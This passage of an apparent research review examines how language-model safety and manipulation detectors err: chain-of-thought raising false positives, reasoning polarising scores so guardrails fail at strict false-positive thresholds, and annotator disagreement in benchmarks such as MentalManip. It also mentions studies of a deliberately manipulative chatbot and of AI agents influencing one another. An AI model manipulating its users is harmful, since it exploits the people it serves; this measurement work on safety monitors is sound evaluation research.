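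The check on the intent summaries also used only manipulative dialogues. Two annotators identified the manipulator in each of the 50 dialogues, and 82% of the summaries pointed to the right person. The check therefore can't show whether the summaries attribute scheming motives to innocent speakers. If they do, that would be one explanation for the added false positives.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Yang and colleagues had tested chain-of-thought prompting on MentalManip four months earlier, and their models did write out their reasoning. The false positive rates can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report. Five of their eight rows of results match whole-number counts on a test set of 399 manipulative and 184 innocent dialogues, the same numbers as in Wang and colleagues' test. The row for GPT-3.5 with zero-shot chain of thought doesn't fit those numbers exactly, perhaps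 because the model gave no usable verdict on a few dialogues, but its false positive rate must be close to 77%.

| Model and prompt | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.827 | 60% | 0.69 | −0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.769 | 45% | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain of thought | 0.951 | 77% | 0.92 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.952 | 72% | 1.08 | −1.13 |
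| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.980 | 71% | 1.49 | −1.31 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot chain of thought | 0.950 | 77% | 0.92 | −1.19 |

With GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought prompting cut the share of missed manipulation from 17% to 5% and raised the false positive rate from 60% to 77%. Both changes are much too large to be due to chance. The pattern resembles Ma and colleagues' result but is stronger. The criterion shifted substantially, while the gain in d′ was within sampling error. Few-shot prompting had the opposite effect, reducing both correct and false flags.

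GPT-4o already caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues with the plain zero-shot prompt, so chain-of-thought prompting had few misses to correct. With chain of thought, GPT-4o missed 20 manipulative dialogues instead of 19 and flagged 141 innocent ones instead of 133. Yang and colleagues note that zero-shot chain of thought was the second-best technique with GPT-3.5 but the worst with GPT-4o, and they suggest that it may work poorly with more complex models unless the prompt also includes examples. However, the difference between it and plain zero-shot prompting with GPT-4o is nine dialogues out of 583, which could easily be chance.

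GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ from each other much more than chain-of-thought prompting changes either one. With nearly the same zero-shot question, the GPT-4 preview flagged 36% of innocent dialogues and GPT-4o flagged 72%. A prompt's effect on one model's errors may therefore not hold for its successor.

Besides the bias towards conflict and informal speech mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o treated neutral or vague replies as signs of manipulation in its written reasoning. They suspect that the models misunderstand what manipulation is and that reasoning step by step amplifies the misunderstanding. This is plausible, since a model with a bad definition can find more supposed evidence by going through a dialogue line by line.

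Other work suggests that models' misunderstanding of manipulation doesn't depend on chain-of-thought prompting. According to Dartmouth's report *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), models, especially smaller ones, already confused foul language with manipulation in the original MentalManip tests. *PRISON* (2025), a study of the criminal potential of language models, found that GPT-4o often labeled plain instructions "psychological manipulation", such as an order to step out from behind some drapes when the phone rings and carry out a plan. That order doesn't exploit an emotional vulnerability, which the study's definition required.

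### The test behind few-shot chain of thought

Yang and colleagues got their best accuracy by combining chain of thought with examples. Two college students wrote step-by-step reasoning for 42 dialogues, and the researchers used these examples to guide the models. GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.778 and a macro F1 of 0.750, the highest in the study. Ma and colleagues cite this work as showing that the combination "significantly enhances performance".

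The few-shot chain-of-thought results appear to come from a different test set than the others. Precision, recall and accuracy imply that 61% of the dialogues were manipulative in both few-shot chain-of-thought rows, compared with 68% in the other six. The smallest confusion matrices that reproduce all the published scores in those two rows contain only 18 dialogues.

| Few-shot chain of thought | TP | FP | FN | TN |
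|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

This is a reconstruction. The paper gives no test size for the row, and larger tables also fit, such as one with every count doubled. The researchers may have split 60 dialogues 70/30 into 42 examples and 18 test cases, which would support a test size of 18, but the fact that 42 and 18 add up to 60 could be a coincidence.

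If the test had 18 dialogues, each one accounted for 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, so GPT-4o's 1.6-point lead over ordinary few-shot prompting was smaller than the effect of a single dialogue. The model's false positive rate would be 3 out of 7, or 43%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 16% to 75%, which includes GPT-4o's 72% rate with the plain zero-shot prompt.

The different mix of dialogues has the opposite effect and makes few-shot chain of thought look worse by comparison. At its ordinary few-shot error rates, GPT-4o would be about 71% accurate on a set that is 61% manipulative, instead of the published 76%. Few-shot chain of thought could therefore be considerably better than the table suggests, or no better at all. Running it on all 583 dialogues would show which is true for GPT-4o.

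### Newer tests of reasoning before a verdict

No published study seems to have tested a 2026 reasoning model on the MentalManip text. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech* (2026) converted the dialogues into synthetic speech and tested audio models with few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. Precision was higher and recall much lower than in earlier tests on text. But the switch from text to speech could explain both differences, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of chain-of-thought prompting.

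Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, tested chain-of-thought prompting on the MentalManip text. The model had to name which of eleven manipulation techniques a dialogue contained, if any, rather than answer yes or no. With GPT-4o, chain of thought raised precision from 0.30 to 0.37 and lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.56. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, precision also rose, and recall fell from 0.56 to 0.38.

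This is the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found, but the two results may be compatible. When a detector names techniques, many of its false positives are wrong techniques attributed to dialogues that are manipulative. Reasoning could remove some of those wrong techniques without reducing the number of non-manipulative dialogues that get flagged. The effect also nearly vanished on Khanna and colleagues' own dataset of 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, where GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.20 to 0.21 and its recall from 0.31 to 0.32.

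Khanna and colleagues also propose a two-stage prompt. The model first lists what each person says and does, including any mismatch between the two, then infers their attitudes and decides whether there is manipulation. They say this reduces false positives. GPT-4o's precision was higher with this prompt than with chain of thought on the *Survivor* dialogues (0.31 against 0.21), but lower on MentalManip (0.34 against 0.37). The two-stage prompt's *Survivor* scores are also hard to interpret, because its F1 of 0.37 is higher than both its precision and its recall of 0.20. That is impossible if the researchers averaged all three over the techniques in the same way.

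*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same model. It tests two Chinese models with an optional "thinking mode", in which they reason at length before answering. The benchmark covers insults, prejudice, sexual content and similar violations, but not manipulation. In one task, which includes 420 harmless posts, the model must name every violation in a post. In another, it must apply made-up platform rules, some of which permit content it would normally flag.

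| Model | Thinking mode | Safety accuracy | Coverage | F1 on changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Off | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | On | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.5 | Off | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.5 | On | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Safety accuracy measures how well a model avoids flagging harmless posts, and coverage measures how completely it finds violations. Thinking mode lowered both scores for DeepSeek and GLM, so reasoning seems to have increased both kinds of error rather than reducing one at the expense of the other. If safety accuracy is 1 minus the false positive rate, thinking mode doubled that rate, from 3% to 6% for DeepSeek and from 4% to 8% for GLM.

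The reference labels may exaggerate DeepSeek's decline. A committee of three language models, including DeepSeek-v3.1, produced most of them. If DeepSeek labelled the posts with thinking mode off, the test partly measures whether its answers match its own labels. GLM-4.5 was not on the committee, and its coverage fell by 6 points while DeepSeek's fell by 23.

Dong and colleagues' results on changing rules give only weak support to their conclusion that explicit reasoning can be counterproductive for strict rule adherence. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek's F1 rose by 5 points, while GLM's fell by only 2. Reasoning may help models more with applying unfamiliar rules than with recognising familiar kinds of content.

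In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether social media posts contained misinformation. They report that chain of thought reduced both kinds of error, raising precision from 73% to 78%, recall from 79% to 85% and accuracy from 65.6% to 72.1%, but their test was very small.

The study's scores for its four models fit a set of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation, although the share stated in the text is 88%. On such a set, the gain in accuracy is four posts, and labeling every post as misinformation would also give 72.1% accuracy. Wojtczak and colleagues report that the improvement over zero-shot prompting was significant on McNemar's test. If they ran the test on these verdicts, a significant result would require chain of thought to have corrected four verdicts without making any correct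 ones wrong, and even that result would not be significant on an exact version of the test.

### Supplying the reasoning or the rules

Researchers can give a model the missing steps instead of asking it to reason. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) study "soft" hate speech, which uses reasonable-sounding arguments to lead readers to a hostile conclusion about a group. As with manipulation, the harm is in the inference rather than the wording. They generated each text by working backwards from a hostile conclusion, so they know the unstated steps between the text and that conclusion. One step might be that a group harms the community, and another that anything harmful should be controlled.

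Supplying these steps raised detection. On the subtlest texts, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, flagged 23.0% when it saw only the text and 94.2% when it also saw the hidden steps. Su and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the hostility and miss it mainly because they don't reconstruct the argument.

However, the added steps reveal much of the answer. A statement that a group harms the community is openly hostile, so the model no longer has to detect anything subtle. The test also measures only recall because it contains no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

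The human checks on the benchmark suggest that over-flagging could be a problem. Annotators accepted only 64% of a sample of the subtlest texts as valid soft hate. Qwen3-4B left 5.8% of such texts unflagged when it had the hidden steps, so if the sample is representative, it flagged at least 84% of the texts that the annotators would reject. Those texts also started from a hostile conclusion, so they aren't ordinary innocent speech, but the supplied steps seem to have led the model to flag texts in which people couldn't find the hostility.

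In the same benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before answering, flagged 10.7% of the subtlest texts, while the much smaller Gemma3-4B flagged 42.0%. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that generic chain of thought is not enough. But the test included no innocent texts, so we can't tell whether GPT-OSS-20B is worse at recognising soft hate or just more reluctant to flag.

Detailed rules, in contrast, have reduced false positives in a test that did include innocent posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. One set is a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. The researchers compared prompts that only name and describe the forbidden categories with prompts that add the platform's reasons for its policy, detailed rules and exceptions,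 or both. (The "rationale" in these prompts is the platform's reasoning and not the model's.)

With only the category descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the policy's rationale lowered the flagging rate, and adding detailed rules roughly halved it and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample at 55% precision, and GPT-5.6 found 58% at 31% precision. Those figures imply that the two models wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the safe posts.

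The examples in a prompt could still push a model to flag more posts. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written policy with typical past moderation decisions, the recall of Gemma 4, an open model, rose from 0.67 to 0.92 on the random posts, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Examples chosen for similarity to the post under review led to even more over-flagging, particularly for rudeness.

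Bluesky's categories are mostly easier to recognise than manipulation, so the gains may not fully carry over. Still, the result fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion that a poor understanding of the category causes many false positives. None of the prompts in Ma and colleagues' study defines manipulation or tells GPT-4 that anger, swearing and vague answers are not enough to justify a flag. Adding such a definition would be easy to test and, given the Bluesky results, seems more likely to prevent innocent speakers from being flagged than asking the model to think step by step.

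## Reasoning when the false positive rate is held fixed

When two prompts are compared at their default thresholds, a difference in results can come from how well the model recognises manipulation or from how readily it flags text. A researcher who has the model's scores can separate the two by adjusting each prompt's threshold until both flag the same share of innocent text, then comparing recall. Unlike d′, this method doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

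### ROC curves

In an invented example, a detector scores ten texts twice, once answering directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Both columns list the texts in the same order.

| | Direct scores | Scores after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Five manipulative texts | 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.45, 0.38 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.04 |
| Five innocent texts | 0.66, 0.57, 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |

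At the default threshold of 0.5, the direct scores produce three correct flags and two false ones, for an accuracy of 60%. The scores after reasoning produce four correct flags and one false one, for an accuracy of 80%. But raising the threshold to 0.7 also brings the direct scores to 80% accuracy, because it removes both false flags and keeps all three correct ones.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its FPR at every threshold, from one where it flags nothing to one where it flags everything. Recall at a fixed FPR is the recall at the lowest threshold where the detector flags no more than the permitted share of innocent texts.

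| Innocent texts the detector may flag | Recall, direct | Recall, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| 1 of 5 (FPR 20%) | 60% | 80% |
| 2 of 5 (FPR 40%) | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning improves detection when the false positive rate is held at 20%, but it is useless at 0%. One innocent text scored 0.99 after reasoning, higher than every manipulative text, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging it also misses all the manipulative texts.

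The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of pairs of one manipulative and one innocent text in which the manipulative text scores higher. The AUC is 0.84 for the direct scores and 0.76 for the scores given after reasoning. It averages performance over all FPRs, including many that no platform would accept.

### The Apple experiments

Chegini and colleagues at Apple made this comparison on nine safety datasets, four of users' prompts and five of chatbots' responses. The detectors classified each text as safe or unsafe. The eight zero-shot models included ordinary ones, such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and three built to reason: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A ninth detector was Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning.

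Each model ran once with reasoning and once without. To switch reasoning off in models that reason by default, the team started the models' output with an empty reasoning section. In both modes, the team then wrote the start of the answer, up to the verdict, and used the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" as the score.

| Safety detector | Accuracy, reasoning / direct | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning / direct | AUC, reasoning / direct |
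|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% | 0.855 / 0.884 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 77.7% / 80.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% | 0.852 / 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% | 0.882 / 0.879 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% | 0.858 / 0.872 |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% | 0.881 / 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% | 0.880 / 0.894 |

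Reasoning raised average accuracy for seven of the nine detectors but lowered average recall at 1% FPR for all nine. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, the fine-tuned detector at 1% FPR would catch about 40 of them without reasoning and 14 with it, and would wrongly flag 99 safe messages in either case. At its default threshold, the detector with reasoning would catch 77 but wrongly flag about 1,500 safe messages, because its FPR was 15.3%.

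The fine-tuned model has the study's largest gap in recall between the two modes. Before fine-tuning, its gap was only 2.3 points. Some individual test sets were exceptions. On HarmBench, for instance, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's recall at 1% FPR from 13.2% to 28.9%.

Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves AUC. It did for most of their detectors of hallucination (answers that a source document doesn't support), but AUC fell for seven of nine detectors on the safety data. Some of the gain in safety accuracy therefore probably came from a better-placed threshold rather than better recognition of unsafe text.

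On the OpenAI Moderation test set, for example, the fine-tuned detector was less accurate without reasoning (66.6%) than with it (81.4%), but its AUC was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). The published rates imply that about 31% of the prompts are unsafe. If each threshold were set to flag 5% of the safe prompts, accuracy would be about 89% without reasoning and 83% with it.

Reasoning made zero-shot Llama-3-8B less ready to flag texts, the opposite of its effect on the models tested on MentalManip. When it answered directly, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false positives. Its accuracy still fell, so it must have missed many more unsafe texts.

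### Why wrong flags become as confident as right ones

With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned detector's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, a pattern researchers call polarisation. Without reasoning, many were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors tended to have less extreme scores.

To see how it arises, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe". In one example from ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, the probability for a safe input rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Average scores for false positives rose in the same way across several models. Some rise was inevitable, since a text only counts as a false positive if its score ends above 50%, but that doesn't explain why the scores approached 100%.

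Extreme scores are harmless if unsafe texts still rank above safe ones. A detector that gives unsafe texts 0.9999 and safe ones 0.9990 separates them perfectly. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so rescaling them can't help. Recall suffers when wrongly flagged safe texts are mixed with unsafe ones among the highest scores. On XSTest, a set of chatbot responses, the fine-tuned detector with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at its default threshold, but none at 1% FPR and 2.6% at 5%. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at 1% FPR and 89.7% at 5%.

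The probability of the verdict token also has a different meaning after reasoning:

- score after reasoning = P(unsafe | text and this piece of reasoning)
- score the threshold needs = P(unsafe | text)

When a model's reasoning concludes that a text is unsafe, the next word is almost certain to be "Unsafe", even if that conclusion is doubtful. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small Qwen3 models in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. On OpenAI Moderation prompts, the models gave between 94.6% and 99.8% of their sampled verdicts a probability above 0.99, but their accuracy was only 74% to 82%. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to the opposite verdict, the verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict again had a probability close to 1.

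Na found that when a reasoning detector regenerated its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. This is consistent with the finding that the verdict follows the reasoning's conclusion, because the model nearly always reaches the same conclusion.

### Where reasoning helped

The largest exception in the Apple study was CovidQA, which tests whether answers to medical questions are faithful to a source text. At 1% FPR, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 gained about as much. Chegini and colleagues attribute QwQ-32B's result to its low default FPR with reasoning, only 2.4% on this set, which meant that few confident errors interfered with setting a strict threshold.

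Whether reasoning helps also depends on how many false positives are acceptable. Averaged over six hallucination test sets, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Recall was about equal in the two modes at a 3% rate, and at 15% it was higher with reasoning, at 84.8% compared with 77.4%. On the safety data, recall at a 5% rate was still much lower with reasoning, at 40.2% compared with 59.1%.

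This difference may arise because checking an answer against a document takes several steps, while a lot of unsafe text is recognisable from its wording. Na similarly expects reasoning to help with policies that have multiple steps or rules that combine.

### Stated confidence, stricter prompts and averaging

One can ask the model how confident it is instead of reading token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each verdict, and compared that score with the token probability from the same prompt.

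| QwQ-32B, recall at 1% FPR | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Stated confidence performed much worse than the other score without reasoning and slightly worse with reasoning. On three of the nine test sets, stated confidence caught nothing in either mode. The two scores ranked texts in mostly the same order, but stated confidence is coarse, so many texts get the same number. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest number, no threshold can keep the false positive rate within 1% and still catch anything.

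The team also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and a 90% requirement, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Answering without reasoning still worked better overall.

Averaging the scores from the two modes was more successful. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. Averaging can help because when reasoning gives several texts nearly the same score, the direct scores determine their order. In the invented example, averaging the two columns gives a recall of 60%, 80% and 100% at the three FPRs, which matches the better mode each time. The gains on real safety data were less consistent. For zero-shot Qwen2.5-32B, the average had the best accuracy (82.2%), but its recall at 1% FPR was 33.0%, below the 36.1%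 from answering directly. The method also requires running the model twice.

One can also sample several pieces of reasoning for each text and average the resulting scores, which estimates P(unsafe | text) directly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tried this at Meta on real moderation tasks. On one task, it raised recall at 90% precision by 3 to 5 points, with no further benefit beyond about four samples. This small gain is consistent with repeated reasoning rarely changing the verdict.

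On another task, the model gave a first decision after its reasoning, answered specific sub-questions, and then gave a final label. Recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%, but this result comes from a single internal task that outsiders can't examine.

Training can also make the scores less extreme. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training objective so that the probabilities of the possible verdicts moved closer together whenever the model was wrong. This reduced overconfidence with little change in accuracy. They didn't measure recall at a fixed FPR, so it's unclear how much the new scores would help with a strict threshold.

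### Evidence from 2026

Later work mostly agrees with the Apple study, but the closest comparisons differ in more than whether the model reasons. At 1% FPR, Na's small classifier, which outputs only a label, had 44.8% recall, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning detector. The two have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. When Na trained the same Llama model with and without reasoning, F1 was 81.35 and 81.42, but that comparison used the models' default verdicts rather than a fixed FPR. In a second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning detector for text and images were 0 or 1.

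The newest models show the same weakness. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built by their company, Reflection, against seven open models. On users' requests, Reflection's classifier had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5%. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Reflection's classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute such drops to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 or 1. They tested their own product on their own benchmark and didn't run DeepSeek with reasoning off, so the result is better evidence that F1 can hide a large difference than that reasoning caused the difference.

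Reasoning may not always cause polarisation. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reduced it while gpt-oss and Magistral reproduced it. The study suggests that differences in training explain this. But Yaldiz and colleagues found extreme polarisation in Qwen3 on moderation, so the task seems to matter too.

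There is also good evidence that reasoning can reduce both kinds of error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that don't support the claim they accompany. On hard cases from one dataset, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's recall from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowered its FPR from 15.6% to 13.1%. A change in the flagging threshold alone can't explain this, because it would move both rates in the same direction. These figures don't show what would happen at an FPR of 1%.

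### What this means for detecting manipulation

No published study seems to compare recall with and without reasoning at a fixed false positive rate for detecting manipulation or propaganda. In the closest test, *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting raised average F1 across propaganda techniques from 65.61 to 67.34. Those scores come from default verdicts, without fixing the false positive rate, so a small change in how readily the model flags text could explain the gain.

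The Apple results may not carry over, because the models tested were all open and had at most 70 billion parameters. Detecting manipulation may also be more like detecting hallucinations than like the safety tasks, because it can require comparing what someone says with what they want or know. Na suggests that reasoning is most likely to help when a prompt's intent is ambiguous, as it often is in suspected manipulation. But a platform screening mostly innocent messages needs a very low FPR, and reasoning did worst at very low FPRs.

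A detector that returns only "yes" or "no" gives a single point on the ROC curve, so its operator can't raise the threshold. The published MentalManip counts have this limitation, so recall at 1% FPR can't be calculated from them. If token probabilities aren't available, an operator could ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as a score. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that agreement between repeated answers became a more reliable measure of confidence when vision-language models reasoned. But if a detector nearly always repeats its verdict on a given text, most texts will still score 0 or 1.

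Running one model on MentalManip in both modes and saving its scores would be a first direct test. The consensus version has 899 innocent dialogues, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean about nine false flags, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.5% to 1.9%.

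## Errors when people disagree about what is manipulative

A text counts as innocent in a test because annotators labelled it innocent. If another group had labelled it manipulative, flagging it would have counted as a correct detection instead of a false positive. A detector's error rates can therefore change depending on who labels the texts, even when its verdicts stay the same. This is a serious problem for testing manipulation detectors, because people often disagree about what is manipulative.

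### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree on 90% of texts and still have rather different ideas of manipulation. Suppose each of them calls 10 of 100 messages manipulative, but only five of their choices are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither chose. If both had picked their 10 messages at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

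- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each annotator had called half of the messages manipulative, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. By a common convention, which *MentalMARBERT* (2026) uses for labels of mental health disorders in Arabic text, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Fleiss' kappa covers more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for ordered scales.

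Agreement on manipulation varies a lot between studies. In *CLAIM* (2025), which covers courtroom dialogues, kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two annotators answered yes/no questions about how AI agents had influenced each other, and their kappa was 0.27. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only six, but their alpha was 0.61 because alpha on an ordered scale penalizes small differences less than large ones.

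For *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had a teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a psychologist, a communication expert and a teacher label each of 1,021 texts about social influence on young people. Agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the target gave in, excluding the many cases that annotators marked "hard to assess". It was 0.41 on how clearly influence was present and 0.14 on how serious the consequences might be. A manipulation detector's task is closer to the last two questions, on which people agreed less.

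### The disputed dialogues in MentalManip

Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 for MentalManip. They call this level of agreement moderate and expected for such a subjective judgement. The class sizes of the dataset's two versions show how the three annotators voted.

| Votes for "manipulative" | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2,016 |
| 2 of 3 | 802 |
| 1 of 3 | 283 |
| 0 of 3 | 899 |

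The kappa calculated from these votes matches the published value. Two annotators of the same dialogue agree 81.9% of the time and would agree 55.2% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.267 / 0.448 = 0.596. The share of dialogues labeled manipulative is 50% if all three annotators must vote for that label, 70% by majority vote, and 78% if one vote is enough.

Treating one annotator as a detector and scoring their votes against another's labels gives an average accuracy of 82%, recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 27%. Many of those false positives are simply disagreements between two people who read the same dialogue.

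The consensus version leaves out the 1,085 dialogues with split votes. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on both versions. The scores they reported for the majority version are consistent with a test set of 576 manipulative and 224 innocent dialogues, and the error rates below assume that test set.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues missed | Innocent dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
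| Zero-shot, consensus | 0.657 | 32% | 40% |
| Zero-shot, majority | 0.632 | 37% | 37% |
| Few-shot, consensus | 0.724 | 21% | 42% |
| Few-shot, majority | 0.672 | 29% | 42% |

The model was less accurate on the majority version because it missed more manipulation. Its false positive rate was no higher. The zero-shot difference in accuracy is within sampling error, but the few-shot difference slightly exceeds it.

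Disputed dialogues make up only 27% of the majority version, so these averages understate how hard the disputed dialogues are. If GPT-4 Turbo did as well on the undisputed dialogues as on the consensus test, its accuracy on the disputed ones was about 57% with the zero-shot prompt and 53% with the few-shot prompt, give or take 16 points. Flagging every disputed dialogue would have matched the majority label 74% of the time. Llama-2-13B, which flags nearly everything, had higher zero-shot accuracy on the majority version (0.721) than on the consensus version (0.696).

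Testing only on text that annotators agreed about therefore makes a detector meant for borderline text look better than it is. A platform can't discard the messages its moderators would disagree about, and those may be the ones it most wants help with. Like MentalManip, *CLAIM* kept only dialogues with majority consensus.

Testing against only the majority label hides how close the vote was. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, which covers software engineering tasks where language models rate items such as code summaries. They grouped items by how much human raters agreed, and compared each model with a human baseline, which they calculated by scoring a held-out rater against the median of the other raters. The best models from the original studies scored below this baseline overall.

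Some models have seemed to do better than people on the most disputed items. For one such result, on code summaries, He and colleagues put a held-out human in the model's place and found the same advantage. Items count as disputed because those particular raters disagreed, so the raters' agreement is bound to look poor compared with an outsider's. A similar check for a manipulation detector would report its error rates separately for unanimous and disputed texts, alongside those of a held-out annotator.

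Some of the disagreement in MentalManip is probably error. Annotators told Wang and colleagues that long sessions had made them too quick to see manipulation. If a tired annotator's vote causes an innocent dialogue to be labeled manipulative, a detector's correct decision not to flag it counts as a false negative. Other annotators seem to have had different thresholds for what counts as manipulation, which rest wouldn't change.

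### Checking model judges against people

Akbulut and colleagues compared their model judge, which looks for eight manipulative cues, with two kinds of human raters. Between two and five university professors with expertise in manipulation and related subjects labelled the set of clear examples, on which the judge's accuracy was 0.948. The harder challenge set had up to 100 responses per cue, and two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. The paper describes these raters as laypeople, and they were apparently among the crowd-workers who supplied 5,401 annotations for the validation. The judge's accuracy against their labels was 0.573, and its precision was 0.699.

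Experts then labelled a small sample of the challenge set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. The judge's accuracy of 0.573 was measured against the laypeople's labels, which agreed with the experts' slightly less than chance would predict. The judge's agreement with the experts was also very low, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge was right. The sample consisted of hard cases, which lowers agreement for everyone, and Akbulut and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with one another on it.

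They conclude that the judge has learned a "more stable, albeit conservative" representation of the cues. They don't define "conservative", but it presumably means that the judge flags cues less readily than laypeople do. The scores are compatible with this. If the accuracy of 0.573 and precision of 0.699 are pooled across all the cues, the judge found at most 76% of the cues that the laypeople saw, compared with 94% on the expert-labelled set. But it also flagged responses in which the laypeople saw no cue, so the scores don't prove that it flagged less overall.

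*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an attempt to use a language model to identify the tactics in a chatbot's replies. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. The model's kappas with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, so its agreement with them was close to chance and much lower than their agreement with each other.

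The researchers abandoned the classifier and instead had the manipulative chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, then showed users that choice as a label. The label therefore records the chosen tactic rather than a judgement about the text. This works only for someone who controls the chatbot, and the chatbot may choose guilt but write a reply that contains none. However, none of the 12 people in an early trial rejected a label, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed.

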